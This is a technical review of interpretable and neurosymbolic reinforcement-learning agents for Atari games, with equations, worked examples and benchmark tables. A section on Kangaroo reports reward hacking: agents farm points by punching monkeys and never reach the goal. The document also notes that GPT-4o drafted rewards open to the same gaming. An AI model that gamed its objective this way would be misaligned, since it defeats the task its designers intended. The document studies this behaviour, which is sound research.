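Luo and colleagues wanted people without mathematical training to understand the policy, so they asked the language model GPT-4 to explain it. They gave GPT-4 a description of the game, the equations, and named variables. For explanations of a single move, they also gave it the coordinates, the chosen action, and the gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each coordinate would affect the action's probability. They told GPT-4 to base its explanation on the equations.

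Luo and colleagues read some of the results but did not test them systematically, leaving quantitative evaluation to future work. GPT-4 correctly identified the influential variables in the Pong policy. It also claimed that the agent becomes less likely to move up as its paddle rises, but the researchers could confirm this for only one part of the formula.

The set-up is likely to produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. GPT-4 is given the agent's action before it explains why the agent took it, and its prompt includes a suggestion to ask whether the move would earn a point. However, researchers can use the equations to test an explanation directly. If it attributes a move to the ball's height, they can change that height, recalculate the scores and see whether the action changes.

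GPT-4 also doesn't receive the screen image. In Luo and colleagues' example, the agent's paddle has a height of 1.0 in three successive frames and 0.0 in the fourth. The scale runs from the top of the screen to the bottom, so the paddle would have crossed the whole screen in one step, and at least one reading must be wrong. GPT-4 described the paddle's movement incorrectly, and Luo and colleagues think unstable coordinates may be the cause.

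The error can also affect the choice of move. One of the scores for "up" contains −8.2 times the paddle's current height, so misreading 1.0 as 0.0 would raise that score by 8.2, while moving the ball anywhere on the screen would change it by less than 0.2. If the height is misread, an explanation could describe this calculation perfectly and still give the user a false account of the game.

### SCoBots that find their own objects

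Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured how much performance a SCoBot loses when it uses a learned object detector. They used SPACE with MOC to find objects, sorted them into types by appearance, and linked them between frames with a simple tracker. The rest of the agent works much as before, except that it uses ECLAIRE instead of VIPER to distil the small PPO network into if-then rules.

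They tested the detector and the sorting step together on three games. Boxing had the best F-score. Pong's was slightly lower because the detector often missed the ball. In Skiing, the system correctly identified only about four in five objects and labelled many trees as the player. Grandien and colleagues judged this unlikely to be good enough for play. They trained agents only on Pong and Boxing, because Skiing's long-delayed reward makes it too hard to learn without additional techniques. These are the scores for the set-up in each game that worked best with rules and detected objects:

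| Policy | Objects from | Pong | Boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network | Detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | Memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules | Detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

The detector lowered the rule-based agent's score by 0.6 points in Pong and 39.4 in Boxing, even though the detector's F-score was better in Boxing. The F-score counts an object as found if the detected centre is close enough to the true centre. Landing a punch requires judging distances precisely, so small errors that the F-score ignores may matter more in Boxing. These numbers are rough because each agent trained once and played five test games. In another Pong set-up with a smaller network, the rule-based agent's score fell from 10.6 to −3.8.

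The rules are hard to use as an explanation. Grandien and colleagues report that there are many of them, their conditions are long, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply at once. The agent then follows the rule with the highest confidence.

An earlier experiment suggests that it helps to train the policy with the detector it will use. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning on perfect object positions, then switched to positions from SPACE with MOC, without further training. The average score fell from 20 to −11 in Pong and from 36 to 8.4 in Boxing. Grandien and colleagues' Pong agents learned with the detector's errors from the start and lost far fewer points. They also used PPO and a tracker, so training with the detector may not be the only reason.

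### Searching for expressions

*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffSES, which keeps its perception network fixed while the policy learns, unlike INSIGHT. DiffSES takes the position and velocity of up to 16 objects from SPACE and searches for one formula per action. It starts by imitating a trained PPO network. *Genetic programming* then repeatedly changes and recombines the formulas and keeps the best ones, while gradient descent adjusts their constants. The formulas replace the PPO network's outputs one action at a time, so the agent can play reasonably well during the search. In one test, the score fell from 20.2 to 12.2 without gradient descent, and to 6.4 without the PPO network's help.

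DiffSES scored 20.2 in Pong and 792 in Space Invaders, where INSIGHT scored 1,233. The Pong score is hard to reconcile with other evidence about SPACE, which DiffSES uses to detect objects. SPACE had an F-score of 10.7% in Pong, and when Luo and colleagues trained a neural policy on its coordinates for three million steps, the policy scored −20.6, about as badly as random play. Zheng and colleagues may have tuned SPACE better for DiffSES. Luo and colleagues could not check other games because the published code was incomplete.

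Zheng and colleagues tested how detection errors affect the score in games for a later console, the NES. In one game, they retrained the policy with detectors of different quality, and the score rose from 1,091 at 42% precision to 3,250 at 85%. In another, they deleted objects from the list given to an already trained policy. Deleting an unimportant object every time made no difference, but deleting the important ones 30% of the time cut the score from 7,690 to 4,200.

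Separating perception from the formula can also help an agent transfer to a similar game. When Zheng and colleagues moved their agents to a similar-looking earlier game in the same series without retraining, the PPO network's score fell from 3,000 to 50. The symbolic policy's score fell from 3,250 to 1,950, although its detector had become much less precise. However, the formulas became harder to read in more difficult games, which Zheng and colleagues see as a possible trade-off between readability and performance.

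### A ball two pixels out of place

Even a correct rule can turn a small detection error into a large mistake. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a good Pong formula might estimate how high the ball will be when it reaches the paddle:

arrival height = y + v_y × (x_paddle − x) / v_x

Suppose the paddle is at x = 140, and the ball moves from (100, 80) to (104, 84) between two frames, with positions in pixels and y measured from the top. The ball is moving 4 pixels right and 4 pixels down per frame, so it will reach x = 140 in nine more frames, at y = 84 + 4 × 9 = 120.

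If the detector places the ball two pixels too high in the second frame only, at 82, the vertical velocity appears to be 2 and the estimate becomes 82 + 2 × 9 = 100. A paddle centred there covers heights from 92 to 108 and misses the ball by a wide margin. An error of two pixels is realistic, since INSIGHT's average error of 1.3% in Pong corresponds to two or three pixels.

If the detector placed the ball two pixels too high in both frames, the velocity would be correct and the estimate would be 118, which is close enough to hit the ball. An error that changes from frame to frame does more harm because it makes the velocity wrong, and the agent multiplies the velocity by the time remaining. The agent can often recover because it makes a new estimate at every decision, and the time remaining shrinks as the ball approaches.

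A missing ball causes a different error. Grandien and colleagues' agents set every relation that involves a missing object to zero. A rule that compares the heights of the ball and paddle then gets a difference of zero, as if the paddle were level with the ball, so the agent may stay still while the ball goes past.

Training can also adapt a rule to its detector's mistakes. The detector SPACE sometimes split a ring of fire into four pieces, and DiffSES learned to use the same piece every time. The agent played well, but its symbol for the ring referred to only a quarter of it. Any distance in the rule would have to allow for that, so replacing the detector with a more accurate one could make the agent play worse.

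Most of the INSIGHT agent is still an opaque network. Its perception network has about 70 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues list, or roughly 40 times as many as a DQN. The network's outputs are easier to check than a DQN's activations, because anyone can compare a reported ball position with the screen. Someone checking this way might see that the network put the paddle at the wrong end of the screen, but they couldn't learn from the equations why it did so or which other screens would cause the same mistake.

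## Rules that choose among skills in Seaquest and Kangaroo

Pong mostly requires one skill, moving the paddle to the ball. Seaquest requires at least three, because the player has to shoot sharks and enemy submarines, pick up divers, and surface before the oxygen runs out. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey on the top platform while monkeys throw coconuts at her. Readable policies have performed poorly in such games, as Kohler and colleagues found in Seaquest.

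Since 2023, researchers at TU Darmstadt have built a series of agents that play such games with logical rules. In NUDGE, the earliest, the rules choose every joystick move. In NEXUS, the most recent, the rules choose only a skill, such as fighting or surfacing, and a Q-network trained for that skill chooses the moves.

### A rule with a weight

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, give this example of a rule for Seaquest:

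```
0.73   up :- is_empty(oxygen)
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", so the rule moves the submarine up if the oxygen tank is empty. The condition is a *predicate*, a statement about named objects, and its truth can take any value from 0 to 1. A small function computes that value from the object list. With invented settings, the function for oxygen could be:

truth = 1 / (1 + e^((x − 20)/5))

Here x is the oxygen level, from 0 to 100. The truth value is 0.88 at a level of 10 and almost 0 at a level of 60. The agent multiplies the truth value by the rule's weight, 0.73, so at a level of 10 the rule gives "up" a score of 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64.

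If a rule has several conditions, the agent multiplies their truth values. Suppose that in Kangaroo the statement "the player and the ladder are on the same floor" has a truth value of 0.9, "the ladder is to the right" has 0.8, and "the player is on the ladder" has 0.3. With weights of 1, the rule for going right scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the rule for climbing scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, about 61% for right and 39% for up if these are the only two actions. All these functions are smooth, so a training algorithm can adjust the weights in small steps, as it does in a neural network.

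### How NUDGE finds its rules and weights

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained PPO network to decide which rules to consider. Its method, NUDGE, starts with a very general rule for each action and makes new versions by adding one condition at a time. It scores each version by how closely the rule, acting alone, reproduces the network's action probabilities over a set of recorded states. It also divides by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that a vague rule doesn't score well just because it applies everywhere. NUDGE keeps the best few versions, adds another condition to each, and repeats.

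The network only suggests the rules. NUDGE gives them random weights and then learns better ones by playing:

δ = r + γ v(s′) − v(s)

W ← W + δ ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here v is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come, and W is the set of rule weights. (The update also has a learning rate, omitted here.) Suppose the estimate is 2.0 before a move and 3.0 after it, the move brings no reward, and γ = 0.99. Then δ = 0.99 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.97, so the move was better than expected, and the update raises the weights of the rules that favoured it. If the estimate had dropped to 1.0, δ would be −1.01 and the update would lower those weights.

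Delfosse and colleagues tested this on three small games designed to require logic. In Loot, where the player matches keys to chests, agents with learned weights scored 5.66. Agents with the same rules but every weight fixed at 1 scored 0.51, no better than random play. The rules were also easy to edit. In 3Fishes, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. For a variant where colour matters instead of size, the researchers replaced "is bigger than" with "has the same colour", and the agent scored 3.26 without retraining, compared with −0.37 for a PPO network.

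Readers can also look for mistakes in the rules. One learned rule for 3Fishes moves the player left whenever a fish is close by on that side, without checking the fish's size, so it can steer the player towards a fish that will eat it.

NUDGE also played the Atari games Asterix and Freeway, and did about as well as DQN or better. But for those games, an expert supplied the rules and NUDGE learned only the weights.

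### BlendRL mixes rules with a network

Rules are good at describing where to go next, but it's hard to write rules for dodging a coconut or lining up a shot. Shindo and colleagues therefore train a logic policy and an ordinary convolutional network together, with PPO, and mix their action probabilities:

π(s) = β × π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) × π_logic(objects)

The share β, between 0 and 1, changes from moment to moment. A second set of weighted rules determines it. In Seaquest, for example, an enemy close by raises the network's share. Here is an invented case in which the network wants to fire and the rules want to surface:

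| Action | Network | Rules | Mixed, β = 0.8 | Mixed, β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Up | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

In the trained Seaquest agent, control depends on the learned weights of the rules as well as their wording. The rule that favours the network when an enemy is close has a weight of 0.98. The rule that favours the logic policy when six divers are on board has a weight of 1.0, but the one that favours it when oxygen is low has a weight of only 0.02. Low oxygen therefore hardly shifts control to the logic policy, even though one of that policy's rules is meant to send the submarine up for air.

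These are the scores that Shindo and colleagues report:

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kangaroo | 2,696 | 790 | 3,058 | 4,050 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 2,794 | 837 | 64 | 2,411 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 253 | 2,080 | 122 | 427 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

BlendRL has the highest score of any agent in all three games, but several of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The BlendRL study used a version of Kangaroo that had no falling coconuts, repeated the first level, and started the player in random places. Its PPO score of 790 is the same as in the SCoBots study, which used the ordinary game. In Seaquest, NUDGE scored 64, below the 216 of random play, but it had the same rules as BlendRL, and the researchers had deliberately left out that the submarine can shoot. They wanted to test whether BlendRL's neural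 network would make up for missing knowledge, and NUDGE has no such network.

The human score used for comparison in Seaquest is also low. Shindo and colleagues calculate that BlendRL reached 95% of human performance, but the figure would be 20% with the SCoBots study's human score of 20,182.

Mixing also limits how much of the agent's behavior the rules can explain. When the network is in control, the blending rules show that an enemy was close, but not why the submarine went left instead of right. BlendRL's only explanation for that choice is an importance map.

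### What "left of the ladder" means

A rule is hard to interpret if its predicates don't mean what their names suggest. Shindo and colleagues print some of the functions that define their predicates, and a few don't match the predicates' names. In Seaquest, the truth value of "six divers are on board" is the sigmoid of 1/(6 − n), where n is the number of divers. That gives 0.54 for an empty submarine, 0.73 with five divers and 1 with six, so the value is always above 0.5. The function for "close by" in Kangaroo increases with distance, and is almost 1 for anything more than a few pixels away. If the agent used this function as printed, the rule "use the network if a monkey is close by" effectively meant "use the network if there is a monkey".

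The right definition of a relation like "left of" also depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only on the same platform, while a diver in Seaquest can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the skier has to start turning before reaching the flags, so "left of the flag" has to cover an area further up the slope. BlendRL's definitions were fixed before training, and *GRAIL* extends BlendRL with an agent that learns them.

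Each predicate in GRAIL is a small neural network. It receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, as a fraction of the screen, and outputs a truth value. If it learned from reward alone, it could end up with "left" and "right" swapped, as long as the agent still played well. A language model therefore writes a general definition of each predicate as a short program, and training adds a penalty for departing from it:

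L = L(BlendRL) + (1 − t/T) × c × L(alignment)

The alignment term compares the learned truth values with the language model's at 49 × 49 relative positions. The constant c sets the term's strength. In this version of the formula, the term's influence shrinks to zero as the training step t approaches the total T.

The agent first learned the predicates in games without enemies. It used only its logic policy there, and earned rewards only for major goals. These are the average scores in that simplified setting, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the language model:

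| Source of the predicates | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written for the game in advance | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned from reward and the language model | 3,625 | 981 |
| None (PPO network) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the reward and the language model's guidance to match the definitions written in advance, and its performance improved as the learned definitions moved away from the language model's versions. In Seaquest, reward alone was nearly enough. The learned predicates also made sense when mapped onto the screen. "Left of the ladder" was true in horizontal bands along the platforms, and in Skiing the corresponding area extended diagonally up the slope from each flag.

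Some learned predicates were still wrong. "Left of the ladder" sometimes applied to a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because the reward for getting there was so large. These errors resemble the reasoning shortcuts in the grid games. GRAIL also learns only what the predicates mean. It is still given the list of predicates, the rules and the object positions.

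### One Q-network for each skill

Rule sets that cover every joystick move also become large. Emunds and colleagues print a set of 16 NUDGE rules for Seaquest, with 46 conditions in total. Six rules are for aiming and firing, four for dodging, four for reaching a diver and two for surfacing. The rule for firing left, for instance, requires the submarine to face left and a visible enemy to be on its left at the same depth.

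Their own agent, NEXUS, replaces the six aiming and firing rules with a single skill called "fight enemies". Each skill is a Q-network with its own reward:

| Game | Skill | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | Fight enemies | +1 when the score rises, −1 for losing a life |
| Seaquest | Rescue divers | Picking up a diver |
| Seaquest | Surface | +0.1 when the oxygen refills |
| Kangaroo | Navigate | Gaining height, with a penalty below the first floor |
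| Kangaroo | Handle enemies | +1 for killing a monkey, −1 for losing a life |
| Kangaroo | Collect fruit | +1 for each fruit |

All the skills learn at once from the same games, whichever one is in control. Q-learning makes this possible because its update uses the best next action according to the network being trained, not the action the agent takes next. If the submarine picks up a diver during a fight, the rescue network can learn from that too.

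A *meta-policy* chooses the skill, and it chooses again at every step. Emunds and colleagues compare three versions. In the neural version, another Q-network estimates how many game points each skill will lead to, and the agent uses the skill with the highest value. In the symbolic version, fixed rules make the choice. For Seaquest, they amount to:

```
if oxygen is low or all six divers are on board:  surface
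else if an enemy is close:                        fight
else if a diver is available:                     rescue
else:                                             fight
```

In the neurosymbolic version, the rules only decide which skills are allowed, and the Q-network chooses among those. Fighting is always allowed in Seaquest. Rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing when the oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. If cₙ is 1 for an allowed skill and 0 for any other, the agent makes two greedy choices:

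skill n = argmax of Q_meta(s, n), over skills with cₙ = 1

action a = argmax of Qₙ(s, a), over all actions

In practice, the program *masks* the forbidden skills by setting their Q-values to minus infinity, so that they can never be the highest.

### Low oxygen and a nearby enemy

Suppose the oxygen is at 8, below the threshold of 10, and an enemy is 30 pixels away, within the threshold of 40. There are two divers on board and none on the screen. With invented Q-values, the choice of skill looks like this:

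| Skill | Q-value | Allowed | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue divers | 7.0 | No | −∞ |
| Fight enemies | 6.1 | Yes | 6.1 |
| Surface | 5.4 | Yes | 5.4 |

The neural version sends the submarine to rescue divers, although there are none. The symbolic version surfaces, because its oxygen rule comes first. The neurosymbolic version rules out the rescue and then fights, because 6.1 is higher than 5.4. The fighting network then compares the Q-values of its actions, perhaps 0.9 for firing, 0.6 for left and 0.3 for up, so the submarine fires.

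In the symbolic version, the rules fully explain the choice of skill, such as surfacing because the oxygen was low. In the neurosymbolic version, the rules explain only why the agent didn't try to rescue a diver. It chooses fighting over surfacing only by comparing two Q-values. The rules also can't force the submarine to surface, because low oxygen only makes surfacing an option. The trained agent used the surfacing skill on about 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it.

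Choosing at random among the allowed skills lowered the scores in both games, with a larger drop in Seaquest. The learned preferences are therefore useful, even though they are hard to interpret.

The symbolic rules are short enough for a reader to check for gaps. They send the submarine up when oxygen is low even if no diver is on board, and the player loses a life by surfacing without one. An extra rule could send the submarine to fetch a diver earlier.

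### Short rules and opaque skills

Emunds and colleagues measure how much simpler the rules have become:

| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| NEXUS, neurosymbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

NUDGE evaluates all of its rules and combines them, but the last column treats them as a list that the agent reads from the top until one applies. The difference is therefore larger than the table suggests. The column also leaves out the Q-network that makes the final choice in the neurosymbolic version, which makes that version look the simplest.

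None of these numbers include the skills. NUDGE's 46 conditions determine every move, whereas NEXUS's four conditions determine only which network controls the agent. Emunds and colleagues state that the rules show why the agent selected a skill and the reward shows what the skill was trained to do, but neither shows how the skill works. A fighting network could rely on a misleading cue, as the Pong agents did, and the rules would look the same. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested how well people understand NEXUS agents.

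The extra layer helps little in simpler games. In Freeway, the skill "move up" is almost the same as pressing up, and "avoid crash" is almost the same as doing nothing, so rules could choose these actions directly.

### Earning points without reaching the joey

In Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by staying near the bottom and punching monkeys or catching falling fruit. Emunds and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that misses the purpose of the task. Training rewards this behavior because more monkeys keep coming and the joey is far away.

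Discounting adds to the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a punch earns 1 point every 50 steps, the joey is worth 5 points and takes 300 steps to reach, and γ = 0.99. Punching forever has a value of about 1.53. Going straight to the joey and punching monkeys from then on has a value of 0.99³⁰⁰ × (5 + 1.53), or about 0.32. The agent therefore keeps punching, although the joey earns as many points as five punches. Clipping every reward to 1 would lower the value of going to the joey even further.

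Agents therefore need to be judged by more than their scores. *GRAIL* also counts how often they reach the joey or deliver all six divers in the full games. In Kangaroo, the GRAIL agent guided by Claude had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game. BlendRL, whose predicates were written in advance, reached it 3.48 times. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4,706, but never completed a rescue, while the GRAIL agent guided by GPT-4o averaged 1.05 rescues per game. Evidently, logical rules about ladders and divers are not enough to keep an agent on task if its training still rewards fighting.

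### Scores over six training runs

Emunds and colleagues report the number of divers collected and the share of the climb completed alongside the score. They trained NEXUS, PPO and PQN six times each, with object lists as input. The table also includes their tests of the two earlier agents:

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Kangaroo score | Climb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
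| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, neurosymbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

PPO's 33% did not vary between runs, so its agents apparently always stopped at the same floor. The two NEXUS versions with rules climbed much further than PQN but scored about the same. The neural version had a higher average score in Kangaroo, but its standard deviation of 1,771 was almost as large as the average.

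NEXUS was no better than the older rule-based agents at reaching the goal. BlendRL collected more divers, and both BlendRL and NUDGE climbed further. (Values above 100% presumably mean the agent continued into the next level.) Emunds and colleagues attribute the older agents' results to the detailed human knowledge built into their rules. BlendRL's Kangaroo score here is less than a sixth of the 12,619 reported in its own paper, which shows how much these scores depend on the version of the game and the test conditions.

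The researchers then removed all the threats, without retraining the agents:

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Kangaroo score | Climb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0 | 4.7 | 150 | 33% |
| PQN | 0 | 4.0 | 339 | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 0 | 6.7 | 551 | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 9,417 | 41.0 | 449 | 52% |
| NEXUS, neurosymbolic | 2,483 | 15.3 | 675 | 72% |
| NUDGE | 113 | 7.3 | 1,967 | 102% |
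| BlendRL | 24,756 | 55.6 | 1,944 | 118% |

The rules explain the symbolic version's result in Seaquest. When no enemy is close, the agent moves on to the rule about divers, and it collected more than three times as many divers as before. The neurosymbolic version improved much less, probably because fighting is always allowed and its Q-network had learned to assign it a high value. The neural version, which has the same skills but no rules, scored nothing.

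The results were less favourable in Kangaroo, where the symbolic version's climb fell from 84% to 52% even though nothing in the game could hurt the player any more. Fixed rules for choosing among skills therefore don't guarantee robustness. The cause of the drop may lie in the navigation network, and in that case you couldn't find it by reading the rules.

To test whether the skill rewards alone were enough, Emunds and colleagues used them to train a single PQN network. They tried three versions, which switched between the rewards using NEXUS's rules, weighted them equally, or used weights from a language model. All three agents learned some of the skills but scored far below NEXUS. NEXUS's scores therefore seem to depend on training a separate network for each skill, as well as on the knowledge in the rewards.

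### What the language model wrote

BlendRL and NEXUS both used GPT-4o to write rules, but NEXUS relied on it for more. In BlendRL, researchers wrote each rule in English, such as "Go up to rescue if full divers are collected", and GPT-4o translated it into logic. NEXUS gave GPT-4o the original Atari manual and a list of the available object variables, and asked it for skills, rewards and a program to choose between the skills.

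Several of the rewards it proposed would have encouraged new reward hacking. The navigation reward for Kangaroo gave 0.1 for every step upwards and had no penalty for coming down, so an agent could have earned it by jumping on the spot. The fruit reward gave 0.2 for every step spent at the bell, so three steps there were worth more than a fruit. In Seaquest, the combat reward rewarded any fall in the number of enemies, which would include enemies that left the screen.

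Emunds and colleagues changed all three. They also dropped or merged skills, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. They wrote the neurosymbolic rules themselves by letting the conditions of the symbolic rules overlap. The language model saved work, but people had to read and correct its output. They could do this because the rewards and rules were short programs about named objects.

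Those objects came directly from the game, so NEXUS, like most of the agents before it, did not have to find them on the screen. When Emunds and colleagues hid 10% of the objects and added errors of about 3 pixels during testing, every agent's Seaquest score fell considerably. Agents that were also trained with these errors lost only a little. The rules did not shorten training, since NEXUS used the same 200 million frames as the PPO and PQN agents.

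## How much play each approach needs

Researchers often expect symbolic agents to need less experience than neural ones. NEXUS did not learn from less experience. Garnelo and colleagues' hybrid learned the random grid game sooner than DQN, but DQN is an old algorithm that learns slowly by current standards. A fair test has to use current neural agents and account for the knowledge a symbolic agent starts with.

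### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. That is 111 minutes of play per game, about as long as the human tester practised. The benchmark leaves out games that call for long exploration or a good memory.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes BBF, a Q-learning agent descended from DQN. BBF reached human level within this budget, defined as an interquartile mean human-normalised score above 100%. DQN needs at least 16 times as much play to reach that level.

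BBF learns much more from each frame than DQN does. DQN updates its weights once every four decisions, while BBF updates them eight times after every decision. Updating so often on so little experience makes a network overfit to its earliest games. BBF therefore regularly resets its last layers to random values and moves its convolutional layers halfway towards random values, then learns again from the stored frames.

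The learning target also changes after each reset. DQN's target uses one observed reward, while BBF's starts with ten and soon drops to three, because the extra rewards speed up learning but make it less accurate in the long run. Over the same period, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's, but Schwarzer and colleagues found that a larger network alone rarely improves performance and often worsens it.

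An agent can average human-level scores and still fall below human level in many games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists an interquartile mean of 104.5% and a median of 91.7% for BBF, which scores above the human in 12 of the 26 games. The ordinary mean is 224.7% because a few easy games produce very high scores.

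Progress since then has been slower. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their Q-values, which makes the estimates less noisy. They could run only two updates per decision. At that setting, the interquartile mean was 96% for the group of five, 84% for a single BBF, and 72% for one network of about the same total size as the group. The group learns faster, but it has about 195 million weights to interpret, more than a hundred times as many as DQN, and it took eight times as much computing as one BBF.

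Other neural agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. Some practise inside it, while EfficientZero uses it to look ahead before choosing a move. EfficientZero reached human level on Atari 100k in 2021, before BBF, but needed at least four times as much computing time as BBF. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains world models to predict where the picture will change as well as what it will look like. The paper reports new records on Atari 100k and other benchmarks, with gains of 10 to 45% over the original world models. All of these agents learn from pixels, without object lists or rules.

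### AXIOM and its built-in idea of an object

Some object-based agents also learn a model of the game, but one with parts that a person can inspect. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built one that contains no neural network. It has four parts:

1. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third keeps a collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. Each is a linear formula that turns an object's current state into its next one.
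4. The fourth learns which motion comes next, and what reward, from the object's position, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action.

If a ball is at (50, 80) with velocity (2, −1), the formula for free flight adds the velocity to the position and puts the ball at (52, 79). When the ball is close to a wall, the fourth part selects a different formula, which reverses the velocity. To choose a move, AXIOM simulates many sequences of actions and selects for those expected to bring reward or new information.

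AXIOM's model starts almost empty. When an observation fits nothing it has learned, AXIOM adds a new component, so it can learn from a single event. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge similar components. For example, if the player has lost a point when the ball reached each of three places along the bottom of the screen, merging the components for those events can produce the general rule that the player loses a point when the ball reaches the bottom edge.

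Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games of their own, with plain single-coloured objects and a budget of 10,000 steps. These are the total rewards collected during training:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM with a set distance | BBF | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −76 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 34 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −18 | −48 | −27 |
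| Drive | −49 | −67 | −22 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 234 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 209 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | 189 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 231 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 192 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −38 | −96 | −55 |

DreamerV3 is a neural agent with a world model. AXIOM beat both neural agents in six games and tied with the better one in two. It did worse than both in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well in every game.

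In the "set distance" version, the researchers gave AXIOM one number per game, which set how close two objects must be to affect each other. This version beat both neural agents in all ten games. In Gold and Hunt, its lead depended mostly on merging. Without merging, the agent still had its objects and its planner but lost about three quarters of its reward.

The comparison favors AXIOM in several ways. The people who designed AXIOM also designed the games, building them around objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. BBF ran with almost all of its published settings, which come from a benchmark with ten times as many steps. Both neural agents improved with more play. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the assumptions about objects by hand, and they have not yet applied AXIOM to Atari.

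### Programs that predict the game

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, did use Atari games. Their world model consists of hundreds of short Python programs, which GPT-4o writes after seeing brief stretches of play. Each program covers one regularity, such as "if the action is LEFT and the player is on a platform, the player's horizontal velocity is −2". The model multiplies the programs' predictions:

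p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to a possible next state, and θᵢ is the program's weight. A program whose condition doesn't hold gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect. In this invented case, the player is pressing left against a wall:

| Horizontal velocity | "LEFT means −2", weight 0.5 | "A wall means 0", weight 2 | Combined |
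| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Training adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights fall close to zero. A bad program therefore has little effect, and nobody has to find one large program that gets everything right.

For each game, the model began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, and the agent then played for at most 3,000 steps. That is under four minutes in all. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested two games and a rearranged version of each, one with three balls and three opponents, the other with extra skulls and ladders:

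| Agent | Pong | Three-ball Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Rearranged version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, one large program | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

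PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World in Pong, but PoE-World's score of −12.3 is still a heavy defeat. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, which puts PoE-World about 24% of the way from random play to human level. PPO is also a weak baseline for sample efficiency, and the comparison doesn't include BBF.

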